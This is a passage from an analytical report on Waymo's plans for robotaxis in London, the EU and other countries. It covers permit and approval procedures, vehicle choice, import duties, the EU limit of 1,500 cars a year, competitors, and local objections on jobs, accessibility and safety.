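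TfL can only answer a formal request with yes or no, so a company has to settle any conditions with TfL beforehand. The guide suggests discussing the area, the pickup points, what the cars do between trips, and their number, make and model. It tells authorities they don't have to judge whether a car drives safely, because the national agencies do that.

The veto could therefore work as an informal limit on the size of Waymo's fleet. For example, TfL could tell Waymo that it would accept 100 cars but refuse 1,000. The trade news site TaxiPoint points out that TfL has long said it has no power to cap the number of ordinary private hire vehicles. According to FutureSearch, the Mayor, Sadiq Khan, has asked for a power to cap robotaxis, so he evidently doesn't think the veto is enough. Waltham Forest Echo's *Norway offers lessons for London on self driving taxis* (2026) reports that Jack Stilgoe,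 a professor of science policy at University College London, also wants ministers and TfL to have legal powers to control the numbers.

*Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026) reports that TfL warned in April that no current automated vehicle met its licensing standards for carrying paying passengers. The ordinary licensing rules don't apply to a service with a permit, so this doesn't legally bar Waymo, but TfL could still measure Waymo against those standards when it decides whether to consent.

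Permits also make trips out of London harder. Waymo says Londoners want to use its cars to reach the city's airports, but Gatwick lies outside the capital, and a service there would need another authority's consent. The government doesn't expect services to cross such boundaries during the pilot.

### Taking one car model through the process

If Waymo brought a bZ4X to London under the present rules, the car would have to pass these steps.

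| Step | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval | Vehicle Certification Agency | Whether the car meets the technical rules |
| Registration | Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency | The car's official record, which later shows that it can drive itself |
| Vehicle special order | Vehicle Certification Agency, for the transport secretary | Exemptions from rules the car can't meet without a driver |
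| Listing as self-driving | Transport secretary, on the agency's assessment | Whether the car can drive itself safely and legally, and under what conditions |
| TfL's consent | TfL | Whether London accepts the service |
| Passenger permit | DVSA | How the company will run the service and look after passengers |

Vehicle approval should be easier for the Toyota than for a robotaxi designed from scratch. The Department for Transport's guide for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), says that cars without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to be approved under the present rules. This shouldn't be a problem for the bZ4X, because it is an adapted production car. Toyota and Waymo would still need approval for their changes, such as the automatic doors and sensor mountings.

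The special order deals with rules written for human drivers. One of them forbids leaving a vehicle unattended, and a driverless taxi is unattended whenever it travels empty. To get an exemption, Waymo has to show that the car drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver" and can do all the driving without anyone monitoring it. Waymo must also present a safety case and protect the car against cyberattacks. Remote staff may only advise the software, a limit Waymo already applies.

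The same evidence supports the listing. A listing can restrict the car to certain streets or bar it from driving in weather such as snow. Waymo could reuse much of its I-PACE evidence about driving in London, but it would have to show that the Toyota's sensors, brakes and backup systems perform as well as the I-PACE's.

The DVSA can assess the permit application while the technical assessment is under way. According to the DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*, applicants must submit plans for daily operations, incidents, safeguarding and accessibility, and evidence of their finances. DVSA staff visit the site and inspect the vehicles before they go into use. The agency also consults the emergency services and any road authorities that the service would substantially affect. If TfL consents and the DVSA grants the permit, Waymo can carry its first paying passenger.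 It must then report the most urgent safety incidents within 24 hours of learning about them.

#### What will change by the time the Toyota arrives

If the government keeps to its timetable, the full Act will be in force before the first bZ4X reaches Britain. A formal authorisation will then replace the listing. One company, the "authorised self-driving entity", will be responsible for ensuring that the car continues to meet the self-driving standards. An operator will be responsible for dealing with problems during trips. According to the official guide, the authorised entity will probably be the developer of the driving system or the manufacturer of the car, so in principle either Waymo or Toyota could take that role. Waymo is the more natural choice because it controls the software. Moove might be the operator, or Waymo could hold both roles.

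Permits can last up to five years, but the first ones will last only about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*. If Waymo got one for the I-PACE in the middle of 2027, it would expire in the second half of 2028, which could be a convenient time to propose the Toyota. Waymo couldn't simply swap the cars before then, because a permit covers only the vehicles it specifies.

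FutureSearch thinks early 2028 is the most plausible time for Waymo's first paid driverless ride in London. It assumes that Waymo gets its listing and permit in the first three quarters of 2027, which no agency has promised. On that timeline, the I-PACE service and the Toyota could reach London within about a year of each other.

### Why is the Toyota going to Britain?

Japan and the United Kingdom are the only countries that Toyota and Waymo name as destinations for the bZ4X. The companies don't explain why they chose the United Kingdom, but one plausible reason is that both countries drive on the left. But the I-PACEs in London show that Waymo can manage without right-hand-drive cars, at least for testing. Waymo says its specialists have learned to drive left-hand-drive cars safely on British roads, and the position of the wheel makes no difference to its software.

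A right-hand-drive car would still suit a taxi service better. In a left-hand-drive car, the free front seat is on the right, so in Britain a passenger who uses it gets out on the side nearest the traffic. Toyota has to build right-hand-drive cars for Japan anyway, and can send much the same car to London. This is probably the best practical reason for choosing the Toyota, though Hyundai also makes a right-hand-drive Ioniq 5.

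As in Tokyo, Toyota's service network is a weaker reason, because Waymo and its partners are setting up several of their own service centres in London.

#### How much could import duties matter?

Britain could change its import duties before the Toyota arrives, so the current rates are less useful to know than how large a difference in duty would affect Waymo's choice of car. A duty is a percentage of a car's value at the port. Toyota plans to install Waymo's hardware in Japan, so the duty on a bZ4X would also cover that hardware. An Ojai could come from China without it, as it does in the United States, if Waymo had somewhere in Britain to install it.

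The rates in this comparison are examples. The comparison uses the Ojai's declared value in the United States and the $25,000 estimate for Waymo's equipment. It assumes that the base bZ4X is worth as much as the Ojai and leaves out any duty on equipment that Waymo imports separately.

| | Value at the port | Duty at 5% | Duty at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojai without Waymo's equipment | $38,000 | $1,900 | $3,800 |
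| bZ4X with Waymo's equipment | $63,000 | $3,150 | $6,300 |

At the same rate, the Toyota would incur more import duty than the Ojai. If the Ojai's rate were 10%, the Toyota's would have to be below about 6% for its duty to be lower. Even the largest amount in the table comes to less than 20 cents a trip for a car that makes 18 trips a day for five years, so duties are unlikely to decide which car Waymo uses in London unless Britain taxes Chinese cars nearly as heavily as the United States does.

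#### Chinese cars and driving systems

Britain allows at least some tests of Chinese driving technology. In July TaxiPoint reported that Apollo Go, the robotaxi business of the Chinese technology company Baidu, was running trials in the London borough of Brent with the taxi app Freenow by Lyft. The American connected-vehicle rule targets this kind of system. The British pilot scheme's requirements for vehicles and operators include cyber security, but none depends on the carmaker's nationality.

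A trial with a driver on board is a much smaller commitment than a permanent service. Ministers might object to a large fleet of Chinese-built taxis for security reasons, and Waymo has already seen how quickly American policy on Chinese cars can change. Choosing a Japanese car for Britain avoids that risk, which I think is more likely than import duties to have influenced Waymo.

#### Which car will come first?

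Waymo will almost certainly open in London with the I-PACE. It is the only model Waymo is known to be testing there, and changing cars now would mean repeating part of the technical assessment. Jaguar no longer makes the I-PACE, but Waymo could ship more of them from the United States as the Ojai replaces them in American cities. That would suit a service of up to a few hundred cars. A larger service would need a model still in production, and the Toyota is the only one Waymo has announced for Britain.

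### Wayve, Uber and Baidu

Uber and Wayve have offered paid rides in self-driving cars in London since 3 September 2026. They chose the older legal route, private hire licences from TfL, under which a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the car throughout the trip.

TfL approved up to 15 cars for a year, according to the London Assembly. Kersley counted 12 at the launch, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers in London. The service is therefore too small to take many customers from anyone. Wayve will need the same listing, permit and consent as Waymo before it can remove the drivers from these cars.

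Wayve gains some practice with London's passengers and a working relationship with TfL. Waymo could have taken the same route with its specialists if they held private hire licences, but it would have had to pay a driver for every car. Waymo has much more experience than Wayve of driving with nobody at the wheel, with over 200 million miles on public roads, nearly all in the United States. Baidu also runs driverless taxis elsewhere, but it still needs the same approvals in London.

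### Objections from Londoners

Cab drivers fear being "run off the road" by Waymo, according to Highways News' *London’s mayor says he’ll minimise driverless effect on taxi trade*. Mayor Sadiq Khan has promised to work with the trade and the unions to limit the damage. According to TaxiPoint, he has also pointed out that companies could automate the work of London's 120,000 private hire drivers. Waymo says its service will support hundreds of jobs in Britain, including technicians, test drivers and facilities managers.

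Hundreds of new jobs would not make up for losing even a small share of 120,000. The short-term threat is slight, however, because at Waymo's American average, 100 cars would provide only about 1,800 rides a day in a city of over nine million people. Drivers have more reason to worry about what happens once Waymo can order thousands of Toyotas, which is why the argument over a cap matters to them.

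In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026), the London Assembly's transport committee found that the vehicles on trial are not wheelchair accessible. The companies also plan to run them without a driver who could help older or disabled passengers get in.

Waymo has set up a network of ten British organisations to advise it, including the Royal National Institute of Blind People, Scope and Transport for All. It offers sounds and step-by-step directions that help blind passengers find the car, and lets riders move the front seats to make room for a guide dog. Waymo says about 60% of guide dog owners in the UK report refusals by ride-hailing drivers, which could not happen in a driverless car. The service therefore suits many blind passengers, but neither these features nor the Toyota's automatic doors solve the problem for someone who has to travel in a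 wheelchair.

The law requires the government to consider how far a permit would improve understanding of what older and disabled passengers need, and it requires permit holders to report on what they do for these passengers. It doesn't make wheelchair access a condition of every permit, but TfL could refuse its consent because a service excludes wheelchair users.

Waymo says its cars have 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers where it operates, and 84% fewer injury crashes with cyclists. The committee was not convinced that results from American cities would apply to London's complex roads. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless cars arrived there, questioned the companies' safety claims in evidence to the committee. Witnesses also described cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres, which can delay buses and endanger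 other road users even when nobody crashes.

The committee also heard about poor interactions with the emergency services. A Waymo car drove into an active crime scene in Harlesden, London, according to Waltham Forest Echo. Waymo's test cars in London carry specialists, so the software may not have been at fault. But the incident resembles the problems with police and closed lanes that led to Waymo's American recalls in November. Waymo will have to satisfy British regulators that it has fixed those problems. It says it is strengthening its relationships with London's emergency services.

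The committee itself can't block a permit. In August it said it would not expect TfL to consent to fully driverless services yet, and in October it called on the government to give TfL the power to license them. London elects its next mayor in May 2028, so TfL may have to decide on the Toyota during the campaign or under a new mayor.

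## Do more car models help Waymo in the European Union and elsewhere?

In the European Union, a second or third car model could raise the number of robotaxis Waymo may add each year, because the only approval valid in every member state is limited to 1,500 driverless cars of each type a year. Waymo is unlikely to reach that limit soon. In the EU, it has announced services only in Germany and Spain, and it has not yet carried a paying passenger in either country.

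### The limit of 1,500 cars a year

In the United States carmakers certify their own cars, but in the EU an authority has to approve a model before it goes on sale. A driverless car needs approval for both its driving system and the whole vehicle.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for the driving system. It covers cars that work within a predefined area, cars that run between two fixed points, and cars that park themselves. A robotaxi belongs to the first group. Its manufacturer has to show that the system creates no "unreasonable risk", meaning no more than a human-driven car in a comparable service. As in Britain, remote staff may help the system but may not drive the car.

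Approving the whole vehicle is harder because many of the ordinary rules assume that a person is driving. In 2022 the European Union therefore let driverless cars use its approval scheme for cars built in small numbers, which exempts them from some of those rules, to allow a "progressive but quick introduction of the technology". An annex to the EU's main law on vehicle approval, *Small Series and End-of-Series Limits* (2020), limits passenger cars under the scheme to 1,500 of one type a year. The limit covers the whole Union, so cars of the same type for Munich and Madrid would count towards the same 1,500.

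The last column of this table assumes that each robotaxi lasts five years.

| Approved types | New cars per year | Total after three years | Largest fleet Waymo could maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,500 | 4,500 | 7,500 |
| Two | 3,000 | 9,000 | 15,000 |
| Three | 4,500 | 13,500 | 22,500 |

With three types, Waymo could add more cars in one year than it had in its fleet in October 2026. Even one type would be enough for a larger service than the one in the San Francisco area, where Waymo had just over 1,200 robotaxis in September.

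Popa writes that Europe "cannot take these numbers", meaning the tens of thousands of Ioniq 5s that Hyundai plans to build for Waymo. That is true in any single year, but Waymo has given no sign of wanting that many there. It plans around 100 cars for Tokyo, and a service of that size in Munich would use a fifteenth of the allowance for one type.

Adapting a new model just to get another 1,500 cars a year would be expensive. If the work cost $100 million, as in the earlier example, that would add about $67,000 per car in the first year's allowance. But Waymo is already preparing three models for other markets, so in the EU it would mainly have to pay for their approval and for the parts and training that each extra model requires.

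### Types and manufacturers

The Ojai, the Ioniq 5 and the bZ4X would almost certainly count as three types. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines a type as a group of vehicles that share listed features, and treats variants and versions as part of the same type. The separate rules for driving systems put cars in different types if they differ in the design of the system or in features that significantly affect how well it performs. The Ojai is a tall van and the other two are crossovers. All three come from unrelated carmakers and have different bodies and sensor positions, so they should be different enough under both definitions.

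A smaller change probably wouldn't bring a new allowance. In October 2026, for example, Waymo introduced a version of the Ojai with silver paint, new seats and a wireless phone charger. That version would surely count as the same vehicle type as the earlier van. It is less clear whether a new generation of the Waymo Driver would bring a new allowance. The car might need a new approval for its driving system, but the annual limit applies to the vehicle type, which could stay the same.

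The law also allows Waymo to be the manufacturer of a car that another company builds. The manufacturer is whoever is responsible for the approval and for ensuring that each car matches the approved type, even if it builds only part of the car. Under the EU's multi-stage approval, Zeekr or Hyundai could obtain approval for the base vehicle and Waymo for the completed robotaxi. Toyota could more easily be the manufacturer of the bZ4X throughout, because it plans to install Waymo's hardware itself. Because the limit applies to each type rather than each manufacturer, Waymo could take this role for all three models without losing any of its allowance.

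Whichever company takes the role of manufacturer is also responsible for its partner's work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the manufacturer to make arrangements, such as contracts, to ensure that everyone who helps develop, build or run the driving system meets the safety management requirements. If Toyota were the manufacturer, it would need some oversight of how Waymo develops and updates its software. Waymo may prefer to take the role itself, since it already reviews the safety of the complete car and can change the software after delivery.

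### Will the EU lift the limit?

In 2022 the Commission planned to adopt rules by July 2024 that would allow unlimited numbers of driverless cars, but it missed that date. In reply to a question from a member of the European Parliament, it gave a new timetable for ending the limit, in 2025 for automated parking and by 2026 for the other uses (Maran and Séjourné, 2025).

In March 2026 the European Commission adopted the change for automated parking only. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) adds parking systems to the list of equipment that carmakers may fit to cars built in unlimited numbers. These systems work in parking areas at no more than 30 km/h, so they are a much easier case than a taxi in city traffic. Popa reported in September that the limit on numbers still applied to fully automated cars.

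The Commission doesn't seem to consider removing the limit urgent. In January 2026 the EU's transport commissioner called it the biggest remaining barrier for highly automated vehicles, but he also said that it was "far exceeding current deployment levels" and that its removal was needed only for large-scale services in the future (Bonte and Tzitzikostas, 2026, *Authorisation of self-driving vehicles in the European Union*). Deployment was indeed far below the limit at the time, but a company deciding whether to build depots in several European countries needs to know the rules a few years ahead.

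A new international regulation may help. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle rules voted for it on 24 June. Manufacturers would have to show, through simulation and tests on closed tracks and public roads, that their system is at least as safe as a competent human driver, and then keep monitoring it in service. The article gave an estimate of about a month for the regulation to take effect, but a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gave countries six months to object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It will fail only if more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

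Countries that apply the regulation are meant to recognise one another's approvals, so approval of the bZ4X's driving system in Japan could save Toyota and Waymo work in the EU and the United Kingdom. Japanese approval probably wouldn't end the EU limit, because the Commission would still have to allow robotaxis in unlimited numbers, as it has done for automated parking. If the Commission does so, a second or third model will no longer bring Waymo an extra allowance.

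Waymo would still need permission from each country. Member states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads and local transport services, and the commissioner said that few had traffic rules that allowed this. In June 2026, France, Germany, Italy and 14 other countries signed a declaration on coordinating tests across borders, according to Euronews' *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026). The declaration should make it easier to test a car in several countries, but it doesn't permit anyone to run a taxi service.

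### Munich

Germany has had a law on Level 4 driving since 2021, a year before the EU adopted its rules for driverless systems. This probably helps explain why Waymo chose Munich for its first service in the EU. The Next Web's *Waymo is coming to Munich, with commercial service targeted for late 2027* (2026) dates the announcement of the service to 25 August.

Under the German law, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) decides whether to give a vehicle with a Level 4 system an operating permit. The responsible state authority, here Bavaria's, must approve the area where the car will drive. The operator must appoint a technical supervisor, who can switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre remotely. The operator also needs a passenger transport licence to charge for rides.

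A national approval is valid only in the country that grants it. Waymo could use evidence it collects in Munich to support an application in Madrid, but it would still need Spanish approval before opening a service there. For a company starting in one city, this limit matters less than having a law that already covers driverless taxis. Relying on national approvals becomes more burdensome with each country Waymo enters, whereas EU approval would at least spare it from repeating the technical assessment of the car.

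Waymo plans to open to the public in Munich towards the end of 2027, after its usual stages of testing, which start with mapping and manual driving. It expects to test day and night in 17 city districts. In August it said the first cars would appear within weeks, which left about 15 months to complete all the stages. The timetable could slip, as it did in London, where Waymo originally intended to offer driverless rides in 2026.

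Waymo has not said which car will carry passengers in Munich. Its website for the city shows the Jaguar I-PACE and gives a sensor range of up to 300 metres, whereas Waymo has given 500 metres for its sixth-generation system. These details suggest Waymo will at least test with the I-PACE, though it may have reused pictures and text from elsewhere. The I-PACE would be a practical choice for a small service because Waymo already has thousands of them with the steering wheel on the correct side for Germany.

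As in London, a larger service would need a model still in production. Winter is another reason to use a newer car, because Waymo hopes to open around when snow becomes likely in Munich, and it designed the sixth-generation system partly for snowier cities. The bZ4X will probably come too late for the opening, so the Ioniq 5 and the Ojai are the most likely cars for a launch with the newer system.

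### Waymo's plans in other countries

Herger lists ten countries as part of Waymo's international expansion, including Japan and the United Kingdom. Waymo has announced plans for only four of the other eight.

| Country | Stage | Date | Vehicle | Traffic keeps to the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (Munich) | Service announced, beginning with mapping and manual driving | Public service towards the end of 2027 | Not named, but Waymo's pictures show the I-PACE | Right |
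| Spain (Region of Madrid) | Service announced, early preparations | Announced by late October 2026 | Not known | Right |
| Canada (Toronto) | Service announced, early preparations | First riders in 2028 | Not known | Right |
| Singapore | Expansion announced | Announced in August 2026 | Not known | Left |
| South Korea, France, Switzerland, Netherlands | Named in the press only | None | None | Right |

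Waymo says it is "laying the groundwork" in Spain and Canada, a phrase that can mean little more than hiring staff, finding depots and talking to officials. It used the same phrase for Munich, where it also described the stages of testing. It calls Singapore its "next stop".

The evidence for the last four countries is much weaker. Engadget's *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027* reports that Waymo set up subsidiaries in several European countries in the summer of 2026. A company needs a local subsidiary to employ people or sign leases, but setting one up is cheap and commits it to very little. The subsidiaries show that Waymo is interested in these countries, but they don't give a reason to expect a taxi service by any particular date.

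#### Where the country could decide the car

Right-hand drive is most likely to matter in Singapore, the only country in the table where traffic drives on the left. As in Britain, this favours the bZ4X, because Hyundai has not announced a right-hand-drive Ioniq 5 for Waymo. The Ojai might also work, since its sliding doors let rear passengers get out on either side, but a specialist would still have to sit at the wheel during tests.

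In Canada, the place of manufacture may be more important. Canada has changed its duties on electric cars from China and on cars from the United States since 2024, and it could change them again before Waymo carries its first riders there in 2028. A bZ4X from Japan would avoid both trade disputes. It would also suit a new service's small fleet, because it would leave Toyota's plant with Waymo's equipment already installed. An Ojai fitted out in Arizona would have to cross the Pacific and then the Canadian border.

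Being made in China is less of an obstacle for a car in the EU than in the United States. The EU has charged extra duties on electric cars from China since 2024, but they are far below the American tariff of 127.5%. If the total duty were 30%, it would add $11,400 to a $38,000 Ojai, or about 35 cents a trip over five years at 18 trips a day. Security objections could matter more, as in Britain. If they did, having the Ioniq 5 or the bZ4X available would be worth far more to Waymo than the saving on duty.

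A locally built car would help Waymo more politically than legally in Germany. Christian Hirte, a state secretary in the German transport ministry, welcomed Waymo's plan but said Europe should also develop and operate such technology itself. No supplier has built cars for Waymo in the EU since I-PACE production in Austria ended. A suitable car from a German or French carmaker might win Waymo some goodwill from officials, but Waymo would first have to adapt and approve another model.

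A locally built car would make the most obvious sense in South Korea, where Hyundai is based and already builds the ordinary Ioniq 5. But Hyundai builds Waymo's version in Georgia, so Waymo would have to import it from the United States or persuade Hyundai to make the same changes at a Korean plant. Hyundai would have little reason to do that until Waymo announced a service in South Korea and said how many cars it needed.
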